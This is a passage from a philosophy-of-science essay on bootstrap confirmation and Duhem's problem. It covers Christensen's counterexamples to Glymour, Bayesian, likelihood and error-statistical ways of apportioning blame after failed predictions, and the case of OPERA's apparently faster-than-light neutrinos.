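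This is a good argument for varied evidence, but the demand for variety does not follow from the four conditions. Van Fraassen complains that Glymour justifies it by showing that, without it, his account would count a poorly supported hypothesis as well confirmed. "I don't quite know how to distinguish this sort of merit from an objection," he writes. Douven and Meijs add that variety can play no role in the formal definition, which gives only a yes or a no. A hypothesis gets the same yes from one test as from twenty independent tests.

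### Black ravens and pantheism

Morton liked the idea of bootstrapping but worried that "perversely meandering deductions" might lead from evidence to instances of hypotheses that the evidence did not test. Christensen found such deductions two years later.

His simplest theory has two parts, that all ravens are black and that everything is God. Someone who sees a black raven should count it in favour of the claim about ravens, but not in favour of pantheism. The theory, however, also entails an odd equivalence:

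A thing is God if and only if it is not a non-black raven.

According to the theory, everything is God and nothing is a non-black raven, so both sides of the equivalence are true of everything and the equivalence holds. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a black raven. It isn't a non-black raven, so by the equivalence it is God, which makes it an instance of "everything is God". If the bird had been a white raven, the same computation would have given the result that it was not God, a counterinstance. All four conditions hold, so the black raven confirms pantheism with respect to this theory.

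Condition 4 was supposed to prevent this by requiring that the test could have failed. The birdwatcher's test could have failed, but only if the claim about ravens was false, so it did not put pantheism at risk. Douven and Meijs defend bootstrapping against the charge of circularity by pointing out that a bootstrap test can have a negative result. That is true, but it doesn't show that the result is evidence for or against the right hypothesis.

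Christensen used the same trick to "test" Kepler's third law by observing a single planet. Take Mars as the planet. An astronomer who believes all three laws must also accept these two statements:

If Mars obeys the first two laws, *k* for Jupiter equals *k* for Mars. If Mars does not, *k* for Jupiter is twice *k* for Mars.

The statement about equality follows from the third law. The statement about doubling is true because Mars obeys the first two laws, and in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The astronomer now observes only Mars, without looking at Jupiter. If Mars keeps to its ellipse, she computes that Jupiter has the same *k* and counts this in favour of the third law. If Mars strays, she computes that Jupiter has a different *k* and counts this against the law.

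One could object that *k* is only shorthand for *T*² / *d*³, and that a proper test has to determine Jupiter's period and distance separately. Christensen replies that the astronomer can observe Jupiter's period and use the *k* she has just computed to work out its distance. The astronomer will reach the same verdict on the third law whatever period she observes.

### Glymour's revision and Christensen's reply

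Glymour (1983), in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, accepted that the counterexamples made his formal definition untenable. But he thought the fault lay in the details rather than in the idea of a structural criterion, because one new rule eliminated all the counterexamples. The rule forbids a test if *h* entails that one of the auxiliary hypotheses is equivalent to a statement that uses only some of that auxiliary's terms. For example, the hypothesis that everything is God entails that the odd equivalence amounts to "nothing is a non-black raven", which doesn't mention God. The equivalence therefore contains no information about God beyond what the hypothesis already supplies.

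He admitted that this would also exclude some legitimate tests, but he thought that was better in a formal theory of confirmation than accepting spurious ones. Christensen (1990) replied in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* that the new version both excluded legitimate tests and accepted spurious ones.

His example of narrow-mindedness comes from medicine. Suppose a scientist believes that everyone with AIDS carries a certain virus, and that someone with AIDS has a certain antibody if and only if they carry that virus. She tests patients for the antibody, finds it, and takes this as evidence that people with AIDS carry the virus. This is sensible, and Christensen cites a 1985 account of research that used much the same reasoning. The researchers analysed more than a thousand blood serum samples and found antibodies to the suspected virus in over 90% of patients with AIDS or a related condition,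 unlike in the control group. But Glymour's new rule forbids the inference. If everyone with AIDS carries the virus, then "they have the antibody if and only if they carry the virus" amounts to "they have the antibody", which doesn't mention the virus.

To show that the revised condition is still too permissive, Christensen imagines someone who believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life. He also believes that anyone who wears a sudra, a sacred shirt, is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. He sees his neighbour wearing a sudra and praying to Ahura Mazda. From the shirt he infers that the neighbour is a Zoroastrian. From the prayer he infers that the neighbour will have eternal life, since his beliefs entail that all and only those who pray to Ahura Mazda will have it. The revised condition counts this as an instance of his hypothesis.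 Someone who believes instead that all and only Zoroastrians will *fail* to have eternal life can claim the same shirt and prayer as support for that hypothesis.

Christensen also found a problem with Glymour's favourite example. He supposes that the astronomer has two ways of measuring a planet's *k* and uses both on Mars. Her theory implies that *k* is the same for all planets, so it also implies that the value the second method gives for Mars is the value for any bright planet. She observes that Venus is bright, so she can use the second measurement of Mars as a value for Venus. If the two measurements agree, she can "confirm" that Mars and Venus have the same *k*, even though she has observed nothing else about Venus.

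In 1988 John Earman and Glymour revised the account again. Douven and Meijs report that it now banned the use of a hypothesis in its own test, which philosophers had nicknamed "macho" bootstrapping, and they think a minor adjustment of this kind dealt with the criticisms that the practice had attracted. This is too optimistic, because one can often hide the circularity. Aron Edidin had devised a theory with three equations, which we can read as being about a gas:

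*x* = *y*
*A* = *x*
*B* = *x*

Suppose an experimenter wants to test *x* = *y*, where *x* is the temperature of the gas and *y* is the average energy of its molecules, in suitable units. She gets *x* from *A*, the reading of one thermometer. Then she gets *x* again from *B*, the reading of a second thermometer, uses *x* = *y* to convert it into *y*, and finds that *x* and *y* are equal. This test is circular, and the 1988 rule forbids it.

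But *x* = *y* and *B* = *x* together entail *B* = *y*. As Christensen points out, the experimenter can use *B* = *y* to compute the energy directly from thermometer *B*, without mentioning *x* = *y*. This version breaks none of the rules, including a more technical restriction that Earman and Glymour proposed at the same time, even though she has learned only that two thermometers agree.

### Theories with the same consequences

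Suppose now that *B* isn't a thermometer but an instrument that measures the speeds of the molecules, and so their average energy. The theory is then:

*x* = *y*
*A* = *x*
*B* = *y*

Comparing *A* with *B* is now an excellent test of whether temperature equals average energy. But this theory has the same logical consequences as the theory of the two thermometers. Both entail that *A*, *B*, *x* and *y* are all equal, and nothing more. If we decide what a result tests only by what a theory entails, we must give the same answer for both theories, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

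This is the most important result of the dispute, and it applies beyond Glymour's definition. Adding conditions on entailments may rule out particular absurd results, but it cannot distinguish the thermometers from the instrument that measures energy.

The two cases differ in why the experimenter believes that *B* = *y*. With two thermometers, her only reason is that she already believes *x* = *y* and *B* = *x*, so if she gave up *x* = *y*, she would have no reason to keep *B* = *y*. With the energy instrument, she believes *B* = *y* because of how the instrument works, and she could give up *x* = *y* without doubting *B* = *y*. Christensen suggests that a scientist thinks of a theory in terms of "natural" axioms, which express the regularities she takes to exist. She believes the theory's other consequences only because they follow from these axioms.

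Glymour had seen this problem, but as a problem for hypothetico-deductive confirmation. One might say that observations of Mars don't test Kepler's third law because nobody needs that law to derive them. He replied that this depends on how we choose the axioms. We could state the same three laws like this:

The third law is true. If the third law is true, so is the first. If the third law is true, so is the second.

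This is logically equivalent to the usual statement of Kepler's theory, but it is unnatural, and now nobody can derive the orbit of Mars without the third law. Glymour agreed that it might help to say that a result tests the hypotheses needed to derive it from natural axioms, but he thought nobody had explained what makes axioms natural in the relevant sense. Christensen's counterexamples show that bootstrapping needs such an explanation too. If we had one, the simpler hypothetico-deductive account might work just as well, which would remove the main reason for preferring Glymour's.

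In some cases the natural axioms are easy to find. Glymour applied bootstrapping to electronic circuits, where an engineer locates a faulty logic gate by measuring inputs and outputs. The theory of the circuit is a set of equations relating each gate's output to its inputs. According to Christensen, the procedure works only because it also tests a reduced theory, which the engineer gets by deleting sections of the circuit diagram. Those sections serve as the natural axioms. This choice is reasonable because each gate is a separate object that can break while the others keep working. A choice of axioms is harder to justify for a theory of light, where no diagram shows the parts.

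Christensen mentions probabilities as another way to supply what is missing. Suppose the two thermometers would agree with probability 0.95 whether or not temperature equals average energy. Their agreement then has a Bayes factor of 1, so it doesn't support the claim that the two are equal. If *B* measures energy instead, the probability of agreement might be 0.95 if the two quantities are equal and 0.05 if they are not, which gives a Bayes factor of 19. The experimenter has to know what *B* measures to choose these numbers, and she cannot learn that from a list of the theory's consequences.

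### Later attempts at repair

Some philosophers tried to improve the formal rules. In *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* (1986), Żytkow required that some possible data count against *h* without counting against any part of the theory that is independent of *h*. In the pantheism example, a white raven meets this requirement even though it counts against the claim about ravens, because of how Żytkow defined independence. Two claims were independent only if they had no consequences in common, and almost any two claims share at least one, namely that one or the other is true. The claim about ravens is therefore not independent of pantheism. Christensen reports that Żytkow acknowledged the problem.

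Ken Gemes and Gerhard Schurz worked on hypothetico-deductive confirmation instead, and restricted which consequences of a theory may count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposals as technical refinements that stop support from spreading to frivolous additions but require more logical machinery. Such restrictions would obviously target the claim that Jupiter's *k* is twice that of Mars if Mars breaks the first two laws, since the claim would still follow with any other number in place of "twice". But the equation *B* = *y* is not frivolous, because it is short, has no superfluous parts, and belongs among the axioms when the instrument is right. Restricting consequences does not settle whether *B* is a thermometer.

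In 1995, Sam Mitchell tried to save bootstrapping by adding a condition based on Glymour's remarks about varied evidence. Culler (1995), in *Beyond Bootstrapping*, argued instead that no account can succeed if it both allows bootstrap testing and requires the evidence and auxiliary assumptions to entail an instance of *h*. She proposed a criterion of similar form without bootstrapping.

Douven and Meijs replaced the logical relations with probabilities. In their version, evidence *e* supports *h* relative to an auxiliary hypothesis *a* if

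P(*h* | *a* and *e*) > P(*h* | *a*)

To bootstrap-confirm a whole theory, the evidence must support each of its hypotheses relative to some set of the others, and must not count against any of them relative to any set. These sets include the empty set, which means assessing the hypothesis without any of the others. The strength of the confirmation is the sum of the changes in each hypothesis's probability relative to every possible set of the others. A theory that scientists can test in many ways therefore tends to score higher, so the definition now takes varied testing into account.

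Their worked example is a theory with four independent hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.25. The evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis by 0.15 given any one of the others, by 0.05 given any two, and by about 0.003 given all three. There are three ways to choose one of the others, three ways to choose two, and one way to choose all three. Each hypothesis therefore scores

3 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.603

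and the whole theory scores about 2.41. But relative to the empty set, the change is zero. Someone who isn't sure of any of the four hypotheses should still give each one a probability of 0.25 after seeing the evidence. The evidence has only made it more probable that all four are true together, from about 0.004 to about 0.008. In this case the holists are right about the evidence, since it supports the set without supporting any single member.

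Douven and Meijs acknowledge a related puzzle. Removing one hypothesis from the theory lowers its score from 2.41 to 1.05 but raises its probability given the evidence from 0.0076 to 0.03, because a theory that claims less has fewer ways to be wrong. They report van Fraassen's conclusion that a successful bootstrap test gives us reason to accept a theory, meaning to rely on it in research and believe what it implies about observable things, but not to believe all of it. They resist this conclusion and suggest that justification might depend on weighing the bootstrap score against probability, though they don't work out how. The probabilities of the individual hypotheses matter more than the score for deciding which hypothesis deserves credit, and in this example those probabilities have not changed.

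### Relative and real confirmation

In 1988 Edidin distinguished *relative* confirmation from *real* confirmation. A successful bootstrap test shows that the evidence supports *h* relative to certain auxiliary hypotheses. Whether the evidence really supports *h* depends on how good our reasons are for believing those auxiliary hypotheses.

This makes the counterexamples less alarming. The black raven does support pantheism relative to the odd equivalence, but only someone who already believes in pantheism has any reason to believe the equivalence. Christensen thinks this more modest reading would take away most, if not all, of bootstrapping's interest. It does give up Glymour's aim of working out from structure alone which hypothesis a result supports. But the distinction is still useful because it directs attention to the auxiliary hypotheses. The comparison of Mars with Jupiter is a good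 test of Kepler's third law because astronomers can work out both periods and both distances without assuming that law.

The distinction also limits the benefit of adopting stronger postulates. In van Fraassen's example, someone who adds the equation for *A* makes the other two equations testable, but a successful test is worth little unless they have a reason to believe the equation they added. Christensen cites a proof by Thomas Grimes that almost any evidence confirms almost any theory relative to *some* true theory. Grimes's auxiliary theories are essentially "if" statements built from the evidence and the hypothesis, much like the trivial premise in the theorem about hypothetico-deductive confirmation, and they can be true without anyone having a reason to believe them.

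We can put numbers on this with the antibody example. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to carry the virus. Let *a* be the auxiliary hypothesis that the antibody is present if and only if the virus is, and let *p* be the probability of *a*, whether or not this patient carries the virus. If *a* is false, suppose the antibody turns up half the time in any case. Then:

P(antibody | virus) = *p* + (1 − *p*) / 2 = (1 + *p*) / 2
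P(antibody | no virus) = (1 − *p*) / 2

The Bayes factor in favour of the virus is therefore (1 + *p*) / (1 − *p*). Relative to *a*, finding the antibody proves that the patient carries the virus, but how much it actually raises the probability of the virus depends on *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the factor is 19 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If *p* is 0.5, the factor is 3 and the probability rises to 0.75. If *p* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.2 and the probability rises only to 0.55. Glymour's original condition gives the same result in all three cases.

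## How should blame be divided when a prediction fails?

The doctor in the antibody example divided credit after a successful test, and she could use the same method to divide blame after a failed one. Suppose a central claim *h* and an auxiliary hypothesis *a* together rule out some result *e*, but *e* occurs. Logic alone doesn't settle which of *h* and *a* is false, so a scientist needs more information. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) point out in *Duhem's problem revisited* that scientists often have this information and solve such problems daily. Philosophers disagree about what the extra information should be.

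### The Bayesian formula

Bayesians start from the scientist's probabilities and multiply the prior odds on *h* by the Bayes factor, P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not-*h*). Since *h* implies nothing about *e* without some assumption about *a*, we have to average over the cases where *a* is true and where it is false:

P(*e* | *h*) = P(*e* | *h* and *a*) × P(*a* | *h*) + P(*e* | *h* and not-*a*) × P(not-*a* | *h*)

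P(*e* | not-*h*) = P(*e* | not-*h* and *a*) × P(*a* | not-*h*) + P(*e* | not-*h* and not-*a*) × P(not-*a* | not-*h*)

Because *h* and *a* together rule out *e*, the first term in the first line is zero. A defender of *h* can account for the result only by giving up *a*. How much the probability of *h* falls depends on how well *h* accounts for *e* in that way, compared with how well its rivals do. Swapping *h* and *a* throughout gives the formula for the blame on *a*.

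### Newton and the Moon

The best-known use of this formula is Jon Dorling's, from 1979. Ancient eclipse records indicate that the Moon is gradually speeding up, if time is measured by the Earth's rotation. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the whole effect. In the 1850s John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation accounted for only about half.

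*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) describes the episode as almost a controlled experiment, since the same observations first agreed with the theory and then conflicted with it. Astronomers had treated the agreement as a triumph for Newton, but they treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Friction from the tides slows the Earth's rotation, so the days get longer and the Moon seems to travel further in each one.

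Dorling asked whether this reaction was rational. In his example, *h* is Newtonian celestial mechanics, and *e* is the observed acceleration. The auxiliary hypothesis *a* is that tidal friction, winds, mountain formation and other influences on the Earth's rotation change the observed acceleration by no more than about 10%. He estimated how a typical astronomer of the time would have bet before learning the results of the calculations.

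Dorling gave *h* a prior of 0.9 and *a* a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. If *a* is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and it might produce almost any acceleration. Dorling put the chance that the acceleration would match the observed direction, and the observed size to within 10%, at 1/20, whether or not Newton was right. If *a* is true and Newton was wrong, some rival theory has to account for the acceleration. Dorling thought the astronomer would give only about 2% of the probability for rival theories to ones that implied an effect of this kind at all. These would have a 1/20 chance of getting the size right, so the probability of *e* is 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.001.

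He had physical reasons for the 2%. In most serious rivals to Newton's theory, as in the theory itself, the equations of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they don't allow any long-term speeding up either. Theories in which gravitation takes time to travel do allow it, but Laplace had shown that one appealing group of them made the effect far too large unless gravitation travelled enormously faster than light.

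The calculation for *h* is now short:

P(*e* | *h*) = 0 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02
P(*e* | not-*h*) = 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0206

The Bayes factor is 0.02 / 0.0206, or about 0.97. The odds on Newton's theory fall from 9 to about 8.74, and its probability from 0.9 to 0.897. For *a* we get:

P(*e* | *a*) = 0 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001
P(*e* | not-*a*) = 0.05

The odds on *a* fall by a factor of 500 and its probability drops from 0.6 to 0.003. So an astronomer with these opinions should have reacted as the real ones did, keeping Newton's theory and concluding that something was affecting the Earth's rotation.

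Most of the blame can fall on the auxiliary hypothesis, *a*, even when the astronomer initially trusts it more than Newton's theory, *h*. Dorling had thought that Newton's theory survived because it started out as the more probable of the two, but further calculation changed his mind. If the astronomer gives *a* a prior of 0.99 and keeps *h* at 0.9, *a* falls to 0.165 and *h* only to 0.75. If *a* starts at 0.9 and *h* at 0.6, *a* falls to 0.067 and *h* only to 0.56.

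The astronomer should blame *a* because hardly any rival to Newton could explain the acceleration without also giving up *a*. If we keep the original priors but swap the 0.05 and the 0.001, the result becomes 50 times as probable under a rival theory with a sound auxiliary as it is with a false auxiliary. The probability of Newton's theory then falls from 0.9 to about 0.11, and that of *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.88. Dorling thinks theories in the social sciences are often in this position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline over the long run under capitalism. Most rival theories implied no such decline, so when living standards rose, Marx's followers could not save the theory just by revising an assumption about employers.

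### Counting only the refutation

Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, objects that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. In the example, a holist denies that the acceleration bears on Newton's theory and on the auxiliary separately, but Dorling begins by assigning probabilities to the acceleration when one is true and the other false.

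Strevens also distinguishes two ways a result can affect the probability of *h*. The observed acceleration showed that *h* and *a* were not both true. Its particular size could also count for or against Newton's theory, for example if a rival theory had predicted exactly that size. Strevens uses an invented case, the Newstein example, to show that evidence can affect *h* in this second way, so the total change in the probability of *h* may not measure how much blame *h* deserves for the failed prediction.

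He therefore asks what would happen to *h* if we learned only that *h* and *a* are not both true. Before the test, the probability that both were true was P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*). The failure removes this possibility and leaves 1 − P(*a* | *h*)P(*h*) for all the others. The part in which *h* is true and *a* is false had a probability of P(*h*)(1 − P(*a* | *h*)). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the new probability of *h*:

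Q(*h*) = P(*h*)(1 − P(*a* | *h*)) / (1 − P(*a* | *h*)P(*h*))

With Dorling's priors, the probability of *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54) = 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78. The same formula with *h* and *a* exchanged shows that the probability of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.13.

The formula multiplies the odds on *h* by P(not-*a* | *h*), which is 0.4 here. It therefore has two features that seem right. The more confident we were of the auxiliary hypothesis, the more the refutation lowers the odds on *h*, as with Clairaut's planetary masses, and the refutation can never raise those odds.

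Dorling reached 0.897 from the same priors by also taking into account the size of the observed acceleration. The refutation alone lowers the odds on Newton's theory from 9 to 3.6. But the observed acceleration had a probability of 0.05 if Newton's theory was true and *a* was false, and 0.0206 if Newton's theory was false, so it was about 2.43 times as probable in the first case. Multiplying 3.6 by 2.43 raises the odds to about 8.74, which is Dorling's probability of 0.897 and reverses most of the drop caused by the refutation.

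With other priors the gap is much larger:

| Prior of *h* | Prior of *a* | *h* after the refutation alone | *h* on Dorling's numbers | *a* after the refutation alone | *a* on Dorling's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.897 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.067 |

In the second and third rows the two calculations blame different hypotheses.

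In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman criticised Strevens for relying on an idealisation that is much stronger than it looks. If we treat Q(*h*) as the probability *h* should have after all the evidence is in, we assume that the result is exactly as probable when *h* is true and *a* is false as when *h* is false. In Dorling's example those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0206. Strevens replied that they had misread his main claim. He said the formula was meant to measure the part of the change in *h*'s probability that comes from the refutation, and that other parts could add to it.

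I think the algebra shows that each side is right about its own question, but an astronomer deciding what to believe about Newton's theory needs to know the whole change.

In the second row of the table, the part that Strevens leaves out determines whether one abandons or keeps Newton's theory. Q(*h*) is the right value for someone who hears from a colleague that the prediction failed but not what the colleague observed.

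A failed prediction can even make the central theory more probable. Suppose that, with *a* false, the acceleration had a probability of 0.05 under Newton's theory but only 0.04 under its rivals. P(*e* | not-*h*) is then 0.0166, less than the 0.02 for Newton's theory, so the failed prediction raises the theory's probability from 0.9 to about 0.92. Dorling calls this paradoxical confirmation by a "refuting" experiment.

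### Where the numbers come from

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem: the student already knows which hypothesis the scientists blamed, and has to find probabilities that give the same verdict. Swapping the two hypotheses but keeping the numbers reverses the verdict, so the arithmetic cannot show which verdict the evidence justifies. She also doubts the numbers, because a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of. And an astronomer who already knows about the acceleration has to imagine how they would have bet on it before anyone had discovered it.

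Hartmann (2024) argues that Bayesianism is a progressive research programme in the methodology of science, but not so much in the history of science. He also doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution.

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) says that the case against the auxiliary rested on the comparatively high prior of the main hypothesis. This is wrong about Dorling's example, because even an astronomer who is certain that Newton's theory is false would blame the auxiliary, *a*. For her, the acceleration has a probability of 0.001 if *a* is true and 0.05 if *a* is false, so observing it cuts her odds on *a* by a factor of 50 and lowers the probability of *a* from 0.6 to about 0.03.

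But she does need the 0.001, and Mayo's criticism is much stronger here. This number is supposed to be the probability of the acceleration if *a* is true and Newton is wrong in some way. Knowing it would require knowing all the theories that might replace Newton's and what each implies about the Moon. Mayo cites Wesley Salmon, who was sympathetic to Bayesian methods but thought the question intractable, since one would have to predict the future history of science. Duhem had much the same reason for denying that experiments could prove a theory by elimination. Dorling's 2% is an informed guess about the theories of the 1850s, with some allowance for unknown ones, and the size of that allowance has no obvious basis.

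### Dividing blame without priors

Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, also thinks that subjective probabilities cannot solve the problem, because one scientist's degrees of belief give nobody else a reason to divide the blame as she does. He uses only *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. He measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another by the ratio of their likelihoods, the Bayes factor.

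In his example, a doctor wants to know whether a patient called Newman has tuberculosis. Two companies, in Madison and Middleton, have each tried a test kit on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 people without it. The Madison kit gave a positive result for 997 of the first group and 2 of the second. The Middleton kit gave 990 and 5. Newman tests positive, but the doctor doesn't know which kit she used. The probabilities of a positive result are:

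| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The result strongly favours tuberculosis whichever kit the doctor used, by a factor of about 499 if the kit came from Madison and 198 if it came from Middleton. Which source the result favours for the kit depends on whether Newman is ill. If he is, it favours Madison, but only by a factor of 1.007. If he isn't, it favours Middleton by a factor of 2.5. Since the doctor doesn't know whether he is ill, she has learned something definite about Newman but not about the kit.

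We can also describe this as a failed prediction. If Newman does not have tuberculosis and this is the Madison kit, a negative result has a probability of 0.998. When the result is positive, most of the blame should go to the claim that Newman does not have tuberculosis. Holists say that evidence can never affect a hypothesis differently from the auxiliary hypotheses tested with it. Sober concludes from this one counterexample that holism is false.

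The effects can also differ only in size. If the Middleton kit had given just one false positive, the result would favour both tuberculosis and the Madison kit, whatever the doctor assumed about the other question. But it would favour tuberculosis by a factor of at least 499 and the Madison kit by at most 2.

Sober's method also gives a clear answer about the Moon if we use Dorling's likelihoods. The acceleration favours not-*a* over *a* whether or not Newton was right, because its probability is 0.05 if *a* is false, but only 0 (if Newton was right) or 0.001 (if he was wrong) if *a* is true. It favours Newton's rivals over Newton only if *a* is true (0.001 against 0), since the probability is 0.05 for both if *a* is false. This asymmetry between the theory and the auxiliary exists before anyone chooses a prior for either.

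The likelihoods can be hard to get. The companies could count the test results among people with and without tuberculosis, but nobody can collect cases in which Newton's theory is false and do the same. Sober says that a special feature of his example is that each combination of hypotheses gives the evidence a definite probability. "Newton's theory is false" doesn't give the Moon's acceleration a definite probability until someone specifies an alternative theory.

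His example also shows the value of studying an auxiliary hypothesis beforehand. Suppose the doctor knows that she used the Madison kit but remembers that its error rates are only estimates. Newman's result is now one more piece of data about the kit. If he isn't ill, the estimated false positive rate rises from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,001. The rate remains very low because the kit had already been tried on 2,000 people, so blaming the kit is still a poor explanation of his result.

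### Testing the auxiliary by itself

Mayo wants scientists to investigate auxiliary hypotheses in this way. Her approach, error statistics, uses probabilities to describe how reliable a test is and doesn't assign them to hypotheses. A hypothesis passes a *severe test* if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. To blame an auxiliary hypothesis, a scientist has to show that its denial has passed a severe test, not just that the denial would explain the failure.

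In the Moon example, Dorling's astronomer ends up almost certain that something is affecting the Earth's rotation. Mayo thinks the anomaly alone justified much less. Astronomers had only modest evidence that influences on the Earth's rotation were negligible. Because they couldn't rule out an error in that assumption, they couldn't conclude that Newton's theory was at fault. But they hadn't shown that the assumption was wrong either, so on her view they should have left both hypotheses open until someone produced positive evidence about the tides.

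Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. A doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other disease that causes the same symptoms or estimating how probable each one is. Similarly, a physicist can test whether one part of the apparatus is working without having an opinion about the theory the apparatus is meant to test.

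Such tests can also count against a suggested cause. If someone blames a failure on a particular factor, an experimenter can create conditions in which that factor should produce the anomalous result if it can. If the result doesn't appear, the factor was probably not responsible. Mayo stresses that many suggested causes fail such tests because they could not have produced an effect of the right size or pattern even if they were present.

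She also explains why an excuse for a failed prediction is weak when a researcher finds it by searching the data. Suppose he believes that a substance causes lung cancer, but finds no more cancer among people exposed to it than among others. He then searches the data, finds that the exposed people took more vitamins, and proposes that the vitamins protected them. This fits the data, but he would probably have found a similar explanation even if the vitamins had no effect. If he checks 20 unrelated factors, each with a 1% chance of showing a spurious difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the 1% error rate for a single comparison doesn't apply to his search.

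Mayo's main historical example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice the deflection that Newton's law gives if light has mass. One set of results disagreed with Einstein, and Arthur Eddington, who believed in the theory, blamed a distorted mirror. His belief gave nobody a reason to agree, and made Newton's supporters more suspicious. The argument that counted was a detailed analysis of the data that implicated the mirror's distortion, and that people could check whatever they thought of Einstein.

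### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A more recent case shows the whole process from anomaly to repair. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced a measurement of the speed of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. The neutrinos travelled about 730 kilometres from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the neutrinos appeared to be faster than light by about one part in 40,000. The collaboration estimated the uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so random error was very unlikely to explain the early arrival.

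The central claim was that neutrinos cannot travel faster than light. The auxiliary hypotheses were that the physicists had measured the length of the neutrinos' path correctly, that the clocks at both ends of it agreed, and that they had allowed for the delay in every cable and circuit.

Most physicists suspected the auxiliaries from the start, with good reason. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached the Earth within a few hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had much less energy than CERN's. In Bayesian terms, relativity had a very high prior and the auxiliaries as a group had a lower one. But this calculation doesn't help to choose between the distance, the clocks and the cables.

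The collaboration first repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN, which made it easier to tell when each neutrino had left. The neutrinos again appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This was a severe test of one auxiliary hypothesis, that the physicists had matched the neutrinos correctly to the long pulses in the original experiment. But both experiments used the same timing equipment at Gran Sasso, so the repeat could not reveal an error there that shifted both results by the same amount.

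In February 2012 the collaboration reported two faults in this equipment. An optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock was not properly connected, which could make the neutrinos seem early. The clock's oscillator was also running at slightly the wrong rate, but this could make them seem late. Someone who found only the oscillator fault would therefore have identified a false auxiliary hypothesis without explaining why the neutrinos seemed early.

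OPERA's physicists still had to show that the loose fibre had caused an error of the right size during the experiment. They and the physicists of LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, compared the times at which the two detectors had recorded the same muons, particles produced by cosmic rays. For roughly three years, up to the end of 2011, the difference between those times was shifted by about 73 nanoseconds. The comparison didn't involve CERN's neutrinos, so it would have come out the same whether or not they were faster than light.

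Physicists then tested the central claim itself with better measurements. In March 2012 the team running ICARUS, a third detector at Gran Sasso, reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived at the time expected for light. In May CERN sent a new series of short pulses, and OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and a fourth detector, Borexino, all obtained speeds consistent with that of light. Finding the loose fibre had removed the reason to believe that neutrinos travel faster than light, but it took the new measurements to give physicists a successful measurement of their speed.

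Prior probabilities justified spending months checking cables before revising physics, and anyone who had to act in the meantime needed a view about which explanation was more probable. The muon comparison, a separate test, justified blaming the fibre, even to somebody who had expected neutrinos to travel faster than light.

### When a separate test is impossible

Sometimes scientists cannot yet test the auxiliary hypothesis separately. Astronomers in the 1850s used the Earth's rotation as their clock and had no better clock to check it against. But they could have looked for other consequences of a lengthening day. If the day is getting longer, the Sun and the planets should also seem to speed up, each in proportion to its ordinary motion across the sky. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found matching irregularities in the motions of the Moon, the Sun, Mercury and Venus, which pointed to the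 Earth's rotation as their common cause. From the 1950s, astronomers could compare the rotation with atomic clocks. Until they had the instruments and ideas for such tests, anyone who had to predict the next eclipse would have found it hard to follow Mayo's advice to leave the question open.

The problem is worse when every available test depends on *h* and *a* in the same way. Suppose a man steps on his bathroom scale and it shows 2 kilograms more than last month. Either he has gained weight or the scale now reads too high. He can weigh himself fifty more times, but each reading is equally probable under both explanations. The Bayes factor between them is always 1, so if he began by thinking a weight gain six times more probable than a faulty scale, he will still think so after the fiftieth reading.

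A Bayesian can still report odds of six to one here, but those odds come from what the man already knew about his diet and his scale, and the new readings don't change them. Sober would say that the readings favour neither explanation, and Mayo would say that neither has passed a severe test. These answers are compatible, and all three imply that more data of the same kind won't help. They also imply that he needs a different check, such as weighing himself on a second scale or weighing an object of known weight on his own.

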